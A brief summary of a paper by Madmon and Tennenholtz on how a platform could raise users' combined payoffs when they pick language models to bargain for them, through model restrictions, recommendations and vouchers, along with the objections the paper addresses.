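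Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from bargaining between real language models. Two users, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models. In the only equilibrium, both choose versions of Claude, and their payoffs add up to about 0.073. Restricting both to Gemini models raises the total by about 11%, but only if the platform also excludes one old Gemini version. If that version stays available, the game has a second equilibrium that is worse than the one without restrictions. If the platform recommends pairs of models and gives users vouchers when both follow the advice, the total rises by about 30%. The vouchers cost the platform about a third of that gain.

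The paper considers the objections that markets may correct themselves and that intervention can stifle innovation or harm particular parties. It replies that researchers should develop ways to tell when mediation is needed, and should include outsiders such as tool providers in the model. A higher total for Alice and Bob could also leave people outside the negotiation worse off. A platform that supplies its own models has a commercial reason to restrict users to them, whether or not this helps anyone else.
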